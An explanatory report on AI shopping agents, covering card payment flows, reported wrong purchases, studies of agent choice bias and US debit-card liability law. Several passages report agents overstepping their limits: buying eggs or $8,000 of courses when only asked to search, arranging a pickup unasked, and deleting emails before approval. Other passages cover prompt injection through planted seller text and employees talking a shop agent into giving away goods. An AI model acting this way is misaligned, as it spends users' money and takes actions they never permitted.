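# Authorization, spending limits and liability when AI agents make purchases for users

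## How an AI agent makes a purchase

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a user. Lawyers use "agent" for someone with power to act for another person, but here it means the software. A shopping agent searches for goods, chooses among them, fills in the checkout and pays with the user's money. Several large companies offered such agents by late 2026. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes how an adult can ask Muse, Meta's agent, to look for a gift, and Muse will keep comparing options after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents in ChatGPT to pay, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and many of them already use it to decide what to buy.

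*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes a change from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The user gives the software a goal and limits, and the software works out which payment to make.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user types "buy me one pair of running shoes, size 9, for at most $120 including delivery." The agent turns this request into a search with those conditions and starts reading shop pages. Some shops refuse it at this point. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) notes that an agent can fill a cart and pay, but the retailer decides whether to let it in. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify opened its merchants' checkouts to Muse, while Amazon blocks Muse from its retail site.

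The agent then chooses what to buy. This step differs most from ordinary payment software because a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different results, as Davidovic and Tourpe point out. One run might pick a $110 pair that arrives on Thursday, and the next a $118 pair that arrives tomorrow. The payment systems that process the order follow fixed rules, so if the agent picks the wrong size from a drop-down menu, the purchase will still go through as long as the payment itself is in order.

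At checkout, the agent selects the size, enters the address, picks a delivery option and gets a total. It then needs a credential, which is a card number or a substitute for one. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user first reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a substitute card number for the agent only after the user approves.

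From here on, the purchase is an ordinary card payment. The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes the sequence. The merchant's system sends the amount and card details to the acquirer, the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant. The acquirer passes this information through the card network (Visa or Mastercard, say) to the issuer, the bank or company that gave the user the card. The issuer checks that the user has enough money or credit, then approves or declines the payment. According to Constantin, OpenAI warns that risk systems may also flag a legitimate agent purchase as fraud, causing it to be declined or cancelled.

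The card industry uses "authorization" to mean the issuing bank's approval of a payment, but the word can also mean the user's permission for it. Here, "authorization" means the user's permission, and "issuer approval" means the bank's approval.

The money moves later. The merchant's system usually bundles a day's payments and sends them to the acquirer, which requests the funds from the issuers through the network. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013), a discussion paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, distinguishes clearing, in which banks exchange information about the payments, from settlement, in which they transfer the money.

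If the shoes don't fit when they arrive, the user returns them under the shop's return policy. An agent's involvement need not change this. Under ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the business keeps control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. But when an agent has chosen the shoes, a person might not look closely at them until after the issuer has approved the payment and the merchant has shipped them.

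### Who takes part and what each can see

Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) names the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer and the acquirer as the parties to a card payment, with Visa and Mastercard as the networks that connect them. Neither is a bank. On some other networks, one company is both issuer and payment processor. When an agent makes the purchase, the parties also include the agent developer, which builds and runs the software, and often a wallet provider, which holds the card details so that the agent never has them.

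The user and the developer both have the instruction, because the user typed it and the developer's systems processed it, along with the pages the agent read while choosing. The merchant receives an order listing the shoes, the size and the delivery address. Unless someone passes the instruction on, the merchant can't tell that the user asked for a size 9 and the agent ordered an 8.

Banks have much less information about a purchase than the merchant does. According to the Swiss Bankers Association's *Surveillance society?* (2021), only the merchant can see the items bought. The acquirer receives the amount, the card number and details of the merchant, while the issuer receives the cardholder's name, the amount, the date and the time. The network receives the amount and the merchant's name. That account leaves out online and mobile payments, so it may not apply to purchases by agents, but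 North American processors describe similar limits. Clover's *Levels and processing of purchasing cards* lists the purchase amount, date, category code and retailer name among the data that accompany most consumer transactions. QuickBooks, whose software also processes card payments, sends product descriptions and quantities to Visa and Mastercard only when the customer uses a commercial card.

The card issuer must approve or decline the payment within moments. It typically knows that a shoe shop is charging its customer's card $110, but usually not what the customer asked for. Issuers are starting to get more information. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes a system in which issuers can tell that a payment came from a certified agent, and in March 2026 Mastercard and Google released an open framework that uses signed records to link the user's instructions to the outcome.

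### What a click used to settle

When a person clicks "buy" in an online shop, they present a card and agree to that payment with the basket in front of them. Payment systems rely on these things happening together. The documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lists the questions that arise when software makes the purchase instead.

Is the credential genuine? Checking this is authentication: finding out whether the person or software presenting the card is who it claims to be.

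A payment is authorized if the user permitted it. A user may permit one purchase but not another, and may later withdraw permission.

AP2's documentation uses "authenticity" to mean that a purchase matches what the user wanted. "Match with intent" is a clearer term, since "authenticity" is easy to mistake for authentication. A genuine, permitted payment can still fail to match the user's intent if the agent misread the request or the user left out something that mattered.

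A click was never perfect evidence that a customer had authorized and wanted a purchase, since thieves can click and customers can order the wrong size. But when customers picked items themselves, merchants didn't need to ask whether the choice was really theirs. When an agent does the buying, they might have to. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raises the problem of how a merchant can prove authentication and authorization when software started the payment. The firm expects merchants without a good answer to fall back on fraud scoring and bot detection, which would block legitimate agents as well as fraudulent ones.

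An AI agent can make a purchase with or without the user present at checkout. In a human-present purchase the user approves the final checkout, while in a human-not-present purchase the agent completes it later, under permission the user gave in advance. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group for retail banks, uses the term "agentic payments" only for human-not-present purchases, where permission is "prospective and conditional". It gives the example of an instruction to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old.

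By that definition, the best-known products of late 2026 hardly count. Muse requires approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check every time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected most agent purchases to go to a person for approval at first. But OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

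Even a human-present purchase can leave doubt about what the user authorized. Stripe, the payment company whose wallet Muse can use, says the user approves the transaction total. This approval is good evidence that the user agreed to pay that sum, but weak evidence that they agreed to buy the specific item. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size, which can look like a plausible purchase when the price is right.

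### How agents pay

The simplest method is a stored card. The agent uses a shop's website in a browser, as a person would, and pays with details the user saved earlier. Muse does a version of this on sites that support Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, where it can use the payment and shipping details on file while a separate service handles the credentials. When an agent simply uses a card saved in a shop account, the "at most $120" limit exists only in the instruction to the agent, and the card doesn't enforce it. Authentication is also weak. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, complains that shops don't check again after login, so anyone who gets into the account looks like the customer.

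A payment token is a substitute for a card number, and the company that issues it can restrict its use. The token from ChatGPT Wallet has its own number, security code and expiry date, so shops can accept it with their existing systems. Stripe's wallet, Link, has worked similarly since earlier in 2026. Hill describes the steps in *Giving agents the ability to pay*: the user grants the agent access to the wallet, the agent sends a spend request that explains the purchase, the user approves it, and Link returns a one-time card or a token. Link can restrict the card or token to a specific amount, currency and merchant. Visa goes further in its partnership with OpenAI and binds tokens to specific agents and uses. These restrictions cover only what a payment system can check, which does not include details such as shoe size.

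A user can also connect a bank account. Link lets either a bank account or a card fund its one-time cards, so the merchant may receive what looks like a card payment while the money comes from the bank. In a direct transfer, the payer's bank pushes the money out, whereas in a card payment the merchant's side pulls it in. AP2's first version covers pull payments such as cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. An agent that logged in to online banking with the user's password could in principle make a transfer itself, though Constantin reports that some banks, including JPMorgan, are blocking AI agents.

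Finally, an agent can hold or draw on a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers aim to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar each. These payments don't require a card issuer. Davidovic and Tourpe describe x402, a standard that includes the price and payment in the messages between an agent and a website, so the agent can pay for an online service as it requests it. AP2's developers have published sample code for a human-not-present purchase over x402. Stablecoin payments are less developed than card payments for consumer shopping. Hill listed stablecoins as "coming soon" when Link's agent wallet launched, and Link now advertises crypto wallets among the ways to pay across AI agents.

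### The running shoes, bought wrongly

The user in the earlier example wants one pair of size 9 running shoes for at most $120 including delivery. This time the purchase is human-not-present, so the agent may go ahead without asking again. The purchase could go wrong in the following four hypothetical ways.

| Case | What the agent does | Is the credential genuine? | Did the user permit the payment? | Does it match what the user wanted? |
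|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buys the wrong size for $110 | Yes | The sum is within the limit | No |
| B | Pays $165 | Yes | No, it is $45 over | Not at that price |
| C | Pays $110 a day after the user withdrew permission | Yes, unless someone has cancelled it | Not any longer | No, the user had called it off |
| D | Pays $118 to a seller whose page misled it | Yes | The sum is within the limit | No |

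Case A is the hardest to classify. The user permitted a $110 payment for running shoes, but one could say they permitted it only for size 9, in which case the wrong size is also a failure of authorization. The table doesn't show how much of an instruction counts as permission and how much only describes what the user hoped to get.

Case D covers two different tricks. The page might contain a false description that would also have fooled a human shopper, or it might contain text planted for the agent, which treats it as an instruction. The second trick is known as prompt injection. In both cases, the agent reports that it has made a good find at $118.

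The payment method also matters. A token capped at $120 would stop case B at the point of payment but let A and D through. In case C, the outcome depends on whether withdrawing permission also cancels the credential; a card number saved in a shop account keeps working until someone removes it. With an ordinary card payment, the issuer would have trouble telling A and C apart, or telling either from a purchase that went exactly as the user wanted, because in each a genuine card is used to pay a shoe shop $110.

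## What agents have bought wrongly

The best-documented wrong purchase by an AI agent is a dozen eggs. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, was trying out Operator, an early OpenAI agent that carried out tasks on websites. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to do the search. It then ordered the eggs, which arrived at his door.

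Fowler had asked Operator for a price comparison, but it made a purchase that came to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI had said Operator would get the user's confirmation before buying anything, but this time it didn't ask. OpenAI told The Washington Post it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests the safeguard had failed more than once. It's unclear whether Fowler got his money back. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation rules, and its later agent in ChatGPT asks for permission before a purchase, according to AARP, an American organization for older people.

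In another egg order, from November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, quotes the conversation from Smith's screenshot. The agent guessed that it had misread the line for eggs, but the list didn't include eggs. One of its messages mentions "the cart you checked out", so Smith apparently completed the checkout himself. If so, this was a human-present purchase, and the safeguard that failed was human review of the cart. Landymore doesn't give the price or say whether Smith got a refund.

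Sujith's *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake* describes a much larger purchase. The evidence is much weaker, because Sujith's source is a Reddit post, while Fowler and Smith described their own purchases. According to Sujith, someone asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find learning resources on attacks against machine-learning systems. The agent had access to the user's browser session and bought more than $8,000 of courses without asking. If the account is true, the mistake was similar to Operator's, since the user had only asked the agent to find something and it made a purchase.

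An agent can also spend money without buying anything. The mathematician Hannah Fry and two collaborators gave an OpenClaw agent a real credit card. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*, the agent spent $100 trying to buy paperclips and failed the tests websites use to keep out bots.

Reported trouble with Meta's Muse includes a near miss, described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, and a sale. In September 2026 Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb, a Facebook Marketplace seller in Toronto. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating whether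 Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. Both seem partly true. In EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb attributes the pickup to a standing message setting, but he had expected to be asked again before anyone visited. The same disagreement could easily arise over a purchase, with the user remembering a narrow permission and the software applying a broad one.

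These cases can't give an error rate because none comes with a count of the purchases that went right. They are also a skewed sample, since people are more likely to write about an order of 72 eggs than about shoes half a size too small. A useful rate would require a developer, wallet provider or issuer to publish how many live purchases its agents completed and how many of those users returned or disputed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases. That figure comes from test runs in which the researchers chose the tasks, so it doesn't show that one in five live purchases goes wrong.

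### Agents that trade without asking

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two experiments in which agents traded real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and no one could intervene or approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants were broadly satisfied.

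One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. As far as we know, it hadn't broken any instruction, but the short interview hadn't revealed that he owned the board, which any human buyer would have known. Another agent made an odd purchase that wasn't wrong. It spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself because its user had told it to buy itself something for under $5.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less on average than Haiku as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Instructions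 to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to what buyers paid.

The participants didn't notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This was a pilot among colleagues who had volunteered, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure agents' errors by counting complaints. Users will notice a wrong size when the box arrives but probably won't notice that they overpaid by a few dollars, so even a complete record of disputes would leave out some of the losses.

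In the other experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent was the seller. A modified Claude called Claudius ran a small office shop, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, added better research tools and gave Claudius an AI manager, and weeks with a loss became rare.

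The manager may not deserve much credit. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed locking in a price for a large amount of onions to be delivered in January, both were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them helped more.

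Anthropic gave Claudius, the agent running the shop in Project Vend, no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase. The project is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to persuasion than of how they handle payment. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, they talked Claudius into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training models to be helpful. A shopping agent with the same training might be just as accommodating to a seller, although Project Vend didn't test that.

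### How agents choose between products

Most wrong choices will be more ordinary than a free PlayStation. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary choices using a mock shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

Some of the tests had a single right answer. When the instruction named a budget, colour or brand, the newest models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never failed. They did worse when the right answer was obvious but unstated. Among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the one rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer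 mistakes.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the agent only to buy a good product of a given type for a typical person. They generated 500 scenarios per category, shuffling positions, assigning badges at random and varying prices, ratings and review counts. This randomization let them measure how each change affected the agent's choice.

The analysis used a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. Each product's score, U, is the sum of the effects of its position, badges, rating and the logarithms of its review count and price, plus a term for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks a product is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products.

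For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.060 to a product's score. That multiplies the odds of selection by exp(1.060), or about 2.9, so a product with a 10% chance rises to 24.3%. The coefficient on log price is −1.623, so a seller with the badge could multiply the price by exp(1.060 ÷ 1.623), or about 1.92, and expect this model to pick the product just as often.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
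|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag: 10% chance of selection becomes | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge: 10% becomes | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher: 10% becomes | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that the badge cancels out | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row cancels out | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |

A "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to choose a product if its position stays the same. But advertisers usually pay to move up the page, and for all three models the gain from being in the top row outweighs the tag's penalty, though only barely for Gemini. Columns also mattered, but the favoured columns differed between models. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, as did replacing the web page with a plain ranked list. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row to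 favouring the top.

It's hard to say how many of these choices were wrong, because the user had stated no requirements, the shop had no detailed product pages, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison. People also favour products that are at the top of a page or carry a badge. But a user who would have preferred a cheaper, equally good product has lost money, even if they would have made the same mistake.

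Companies have since replaced all three models, and newer work only partly agrees. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit from October, also measures the effect of position in terms of price. The first slot is worth at most 3.2% for models that respond strongly to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two small models that largely ignore price. When prices are equal, every model tested almost always picks the first slot. Position therefore looks more like a tie-breaker than the large effect Allouah and colleagues measured. The results may differ because this audit varied only price and position, while theirs varied many things at once.

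*Advertising to Agents* (2026) is more informative about newer models, although its agents chose software tools instead of consumer goods. Given two neutral listings, GPT-5.4-mini picked the first 94 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second by 59 points. So position bias persists in newer models, and its direction still depends on the model. Sales language also raised a listing's share of choices above an even split, by 32 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 18 with Sonnet 4.6. The agents gave no extra weight to claims they could have checked.

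The latest models differ widely on at least one related weakness, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) found no detectable confirmation bias in Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but an effect of 42 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is for agents with search tools and may not carry over to shopping, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model is harder to steer.

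### Sellers who write for agents

A seller can exploit these habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. In three quarters of the combinations of model and product category, the rewrite made no significant difference. In the rest, it produced large gains in market share, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover.

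Other sellers do mislead, using manipulative website features that designers call "dark patterns", such as pre-checked boxes and countdown timers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which agents followed such patterns on controlled websites. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) describes two sets of tests for this, DECEPTICON and TrickyArena, and adds its own, in which an agent does the same task twice with the same buttons and scoring, once with an honest chart and once with a misleading one. If the agent's final action changes, the chart is the likely reason.

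Agents can also help buyers avoid a seller's tricks. In the same column as the eggs, Fowler credited Operator with helping him avoid what he called Comcast's "price shenanigans". Software that reads all the small print may do better than a tired person, at least when the small print is accurate. That advantage may not extend to deliberate attacks. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve routes by which a compromise in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another.

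The assistant itself can also steer users, if its owner earns money from what they buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Participants chose sponsored e-books substantially more often when an AI persuaded them in conversation than when the books appeared in ordinary search results. When the researchers then offered a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, the groups' choices did not differ significantly, so it's unclear whether the persuasion left people with books they valued less.

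### Sorting the errors by cause

The request for size 9 running shoes at no more than $120, delivery included, could go wrong for any of these reasons:

| Cause | What happens to the running shoes |
|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The user asks the agent to find shoes, and it buys them |
| Wrong fact about the product | The agent takes a British size 9 for an American one |
| Missing fact about the user | The user already owns the same pair |
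| Missed condition | The price applies only with a paid monthly membership |
| Exceeded limit | Delivery takes the total to $128 |
| Steering by the seller | The agent pays more for a pair with a badge |

An agent may also read an instruction correctly and then lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles, the agent started deleting them anyway. Her inbox was large, and the software apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. An agent could lose "ask me before you pay" in the same way during a long shopping task.

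When an agent's purchase doesn't meet the user's conditions, the merchant is sometimes at fault. In an example from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an agent booking accommodation has read everything on the page for the chosen dates and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If it books and the final charge is too high, the agent's own record is the only evidence of the terms the page displayed. The user's wording also matters. In *Advertising to Agents*, when the requirement was soft, GPT-5.4-mini always chose a tool whose limit on results was too low. In a separate test with a hard requirement, it still did so 21% of the time.

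Spending limits show a similar pattern. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that involved filling a basket on a budget and applying coupons. When the user set a maximum, 85% of the results stayed within it. That is poor for a task that ends in simple arithmetic, and much worse than the near-perfect budget results of Allouah and colleagues, whose agents had to choose only one item. When the user asked to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% of the results fell in the intended range. The agent often treated the figure as a ceiling and spent too little. A spending limit will not catch this error, but someone who wants a wedding gift for around $100 may not be happy with a $60 one.

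None of these causes explains Smith's 72 eggs. His list didn't mention eggs, and nothing in his account points to a seller's influence or a misleading page. He called the error a hallucination, the usual term for output that a language model makes up. The agent had no better explanation.

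## United States law on unauthorized payments

When an AI agent in the United States buys the wrong thing, the user's rights depend partly on the type of card used. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains both regulations and publishes official commentary on them. The drafters were thinking of payments made by thieves or relatives, and neither regulation mentions AI agents.

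Regulation E and Regulation Z both limit what a consumer can lose when somebody else makes a payment without permission. A shopper who authorized a payment but regrets the purchase has almost no protection under Regulation E and a little more under Regulation Z.

### When a debit payment is unauthorized

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an unauthorized transfer is one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. If the bank and the consumer disagree about authority, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorized the transfer.

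However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished the "access device", which means a card, code or other way into the account. The commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to use the card but exceeds that permission. The consumer is "fully liable" for what that person spends and can't recover the money from the bank.

Geoffrey Fowler's case looks similar. He asked Operator only to find a price for eggs, but it bought them. If the grocery account he let it use was linked to a debit card, a bank could argue that Fowler had furnished the means of access and that the agent then exceeded its permission. The bank could also point out that he received a dozen eggs, which may count as a benefit.

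The exception ends when the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. Telling the agent to stop or changing a setting in the developer's app doesn't end it. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the government's online eCFR, lets a consumer notify the bank in person, by telephone or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment the consumer mails it. That provision concerns notice of unauthorized transfers, but a bank would have trouble justifying a stricter standard for ending someone's permission.

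The exception also does not apply when a fraudster tricks a consumer into handing over account details, because under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* the consumer has not "furnished" them. Under the same FAQs, if a criminal hacks a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet, the transfer is unauthorized, even though the consumer willingly gave the card details to a payment company for use in the wallet.

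That example is the closest official guidance on a hijacked shopping agent, but it doesn't fit perfectly. In a prompt injection, the attacker may never see the card details or enter the user's account, because the agent makes the payment with access the user gave it. A user would argue that the attacker initiated the payment through the agent, much as a hacker pays through someone else's phone. A bank would reply that the agent was deceived, as a human shopper might be. The CFPB wrote the relevant answers in 2021, before consumers had shopping agents, and issued them as a compliance aid, which carries less weight than the regulation.

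### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and lists corporations, partnerships and trusts among the organizations. A computer program is none of these. A 1999 model state law on electronic contracts uses a separate term, "electronic agent", to cover software. This supports an argument, though not a conclusive one, that the furnished-device exception can't apply to an AI agent and that the bank therefore has to refund the user.

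That conclusion doesn't follow, because the word "person" appears in the main definition as well as in the exception. A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiates it. If the agent isn't a person and no one else initiated the transfer, the payment doesn't meet the main definition, so the exception is irrelevant. A court might well treat the agent as the user's tool and the payment as the user's own, like an order placed by clicking the wrong button.

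A court could instead treat the developer as the one who initiated the payment. OpenAI and Meta are corporations, so they are persons under the regulation. On this view, the user furnished the card to the company, which initiated the payment by running the agent. The exception then applies, and the user bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting that company's payments. A court that treated the software itself as a person would reach the same result.

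So the user usually loses whichever way a court answers the question. Without showing fraud or earlier notice to the bank, the user can win only if a court finds that another person initiated the payment but that the user never furnished that person with the access device. The user can argue this in at least two ways.

One argument relies on payment tokens, which stand in for the real card number. The exception in the U.S. Code covers a person who received the means of access from "such consumer". A user could argue that the exception does not apply because the network supplied the token and the agent never had the real card. The bank would answer that the network supplied the token only because the user approved it. The bank's argument seems stronger, since a user who asks a bank to mail a spare card to a brother has still given him the card in any ordinary sense.

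The other way is to read "person" as including software in the main definition but not in the exception. This reading might appeal to a court because the statute exists to protect consumers, but it would give one word two meanings in the same statutory sentence.

Interpreting the agent as a tool is even more natural when the user runs it without a developer's service. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium raised the related problem that if consumers build their own agents, there may be no company to bring a claim against. OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the reported $8,000 purchase of courses, might come close to this situation, depending on who hosts it.

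An agent run by the user's own bank could produce a different result. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by the financial institution, but the statute describes this exclusion as covering "an error committed by a financial institution". Under the commentary, consumers aren't liable for erroneous transfers by the institution's employees. The commentary doesn't mention the institution's software, but a bank would struggle to justify treating its software's mistakes differently.

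The same reasoning could apply to some wallet providers. A company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers is a "financial institution" under Regulation E, even if it isn't a bank and doesn't hold the account. The CFPB applies this definition to payment apps whose mobile wallets draw on a debit card. A wallet provider that issues one-time cards to agents may therefore have to investigate errors itself.

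### How lawyers read the exception

Lawyers who advise the payments industry disagree about how clear the law is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 client alert from the American law firm Goodwin, calls the question between users and their banks "largely settled". Goodwin writes that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the result unless the user had notified the bank or the bank had breached its own security procedures. The firm expects the main disputes to be between users and the companies that run the agents.

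The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain, although its member banks would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Its white paper calls it "unclear, at best" how the exception applies to AI agents. It also warns consumers of an "access device trap", in which sharing a password or software key with an agent shifts the full loss to them. The paper misstates the benefit test by saying that a benefit to the consumer makes the exception inapplicable. Under the regulation, a transfer that benefits the consumer is not unauthorized in the first place.

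Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. He asks whether a debit card counts as stolen when an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. He also suggests that the customer might claim fraudulent inducement, having shared the card on the understanding that the agent would never order 260 of anything. This argument seems weak when the agent made a mistake, since fraud normally requires someone to deceive the customer. It would be stronger against a developer that knowingly made false promises about what its agent would do. Lande himself says that customers would have trouble showing they received no benefit.

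Based on the text alone, Goodwin's conclusion is more likely to be right, but "largely settled" is too strong. Goodwin cites no decision about an AI agent and doesn't discuss the definition of a person. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had not yet applied ordinary agency principles to autonomous AI. According to the white paper, federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments by January 2026.

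By early December 2026, neither a court nor the CFPB appears to have decided whether the exception covers an AI agent. In November, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that financial services lawyers thought AI agents could lead to litigation. The Consumer Bankers Association's January paper did not call for immediate new regulation. The association later argued in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that AI needs the kind of clarity that the 1978 act gave electronic payments.

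### What an unauthorized debit payment can cost

Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer according to how quickly they report it. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen owes at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500.

The $500 is a ceiling, and the consumer may owe less. Let *a* be the unauthorized spending in the first two business days and *b* the spending from then until the consumer notifies the bank. The consumer owes at most

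min($500, min($50, *a*) + *b*).

Suppose a thief spends $80 in the first two days and another $300 before the consumer calls. The consumer owes up to $350, which is $50 for the first two days plus the later $300. If the later spending were $900, the limit would be $500. The bank can count the later amount only if it shows that a prompt call would have prevented that spending.

A consumer has a separate deadline of 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorized transfer that appears on it. A consumer who misses the deadline faces unlimited liability for later transfers, again if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented them. If a hijacked agent buys a $110 pair of shoes every month and the first purchase appears on a statement sent on March 1, the user has until April 30 to report it. The user may have to bear the full cost of any pair bought after that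 date and before the report.

It's unclear how the two lower limits apply to agents, because both depend on when the consumer learns of the "loss or theft" of an access device. When an agent pays with a saved card number, the card may still be in the user's wallet. A user could argue that they owe nothing for a single payment they reported promptly, while a bank could ask for the first $50.

A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these liability limits. Someone who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection, and a badly worded instruction to an agent shouldn't raise the limits either. But the limits apply only if the payment was unauthorized, and a vague instruction can make it harder to tell what the agent wasn't authorized to do.

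### Disputing a debit payment

The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* requires a bank to investigate an error if the customer reports it, orally or in writing, within 60 days of the statement that first shows it. The customer doesn't have to prove beforehand that the payment was unauthorized. The bank normally has 10 business days to decide. If it credits the disputed amount to the account in the meantime, it can take up to 45 days, or up to 90 days for many debit card purchases.

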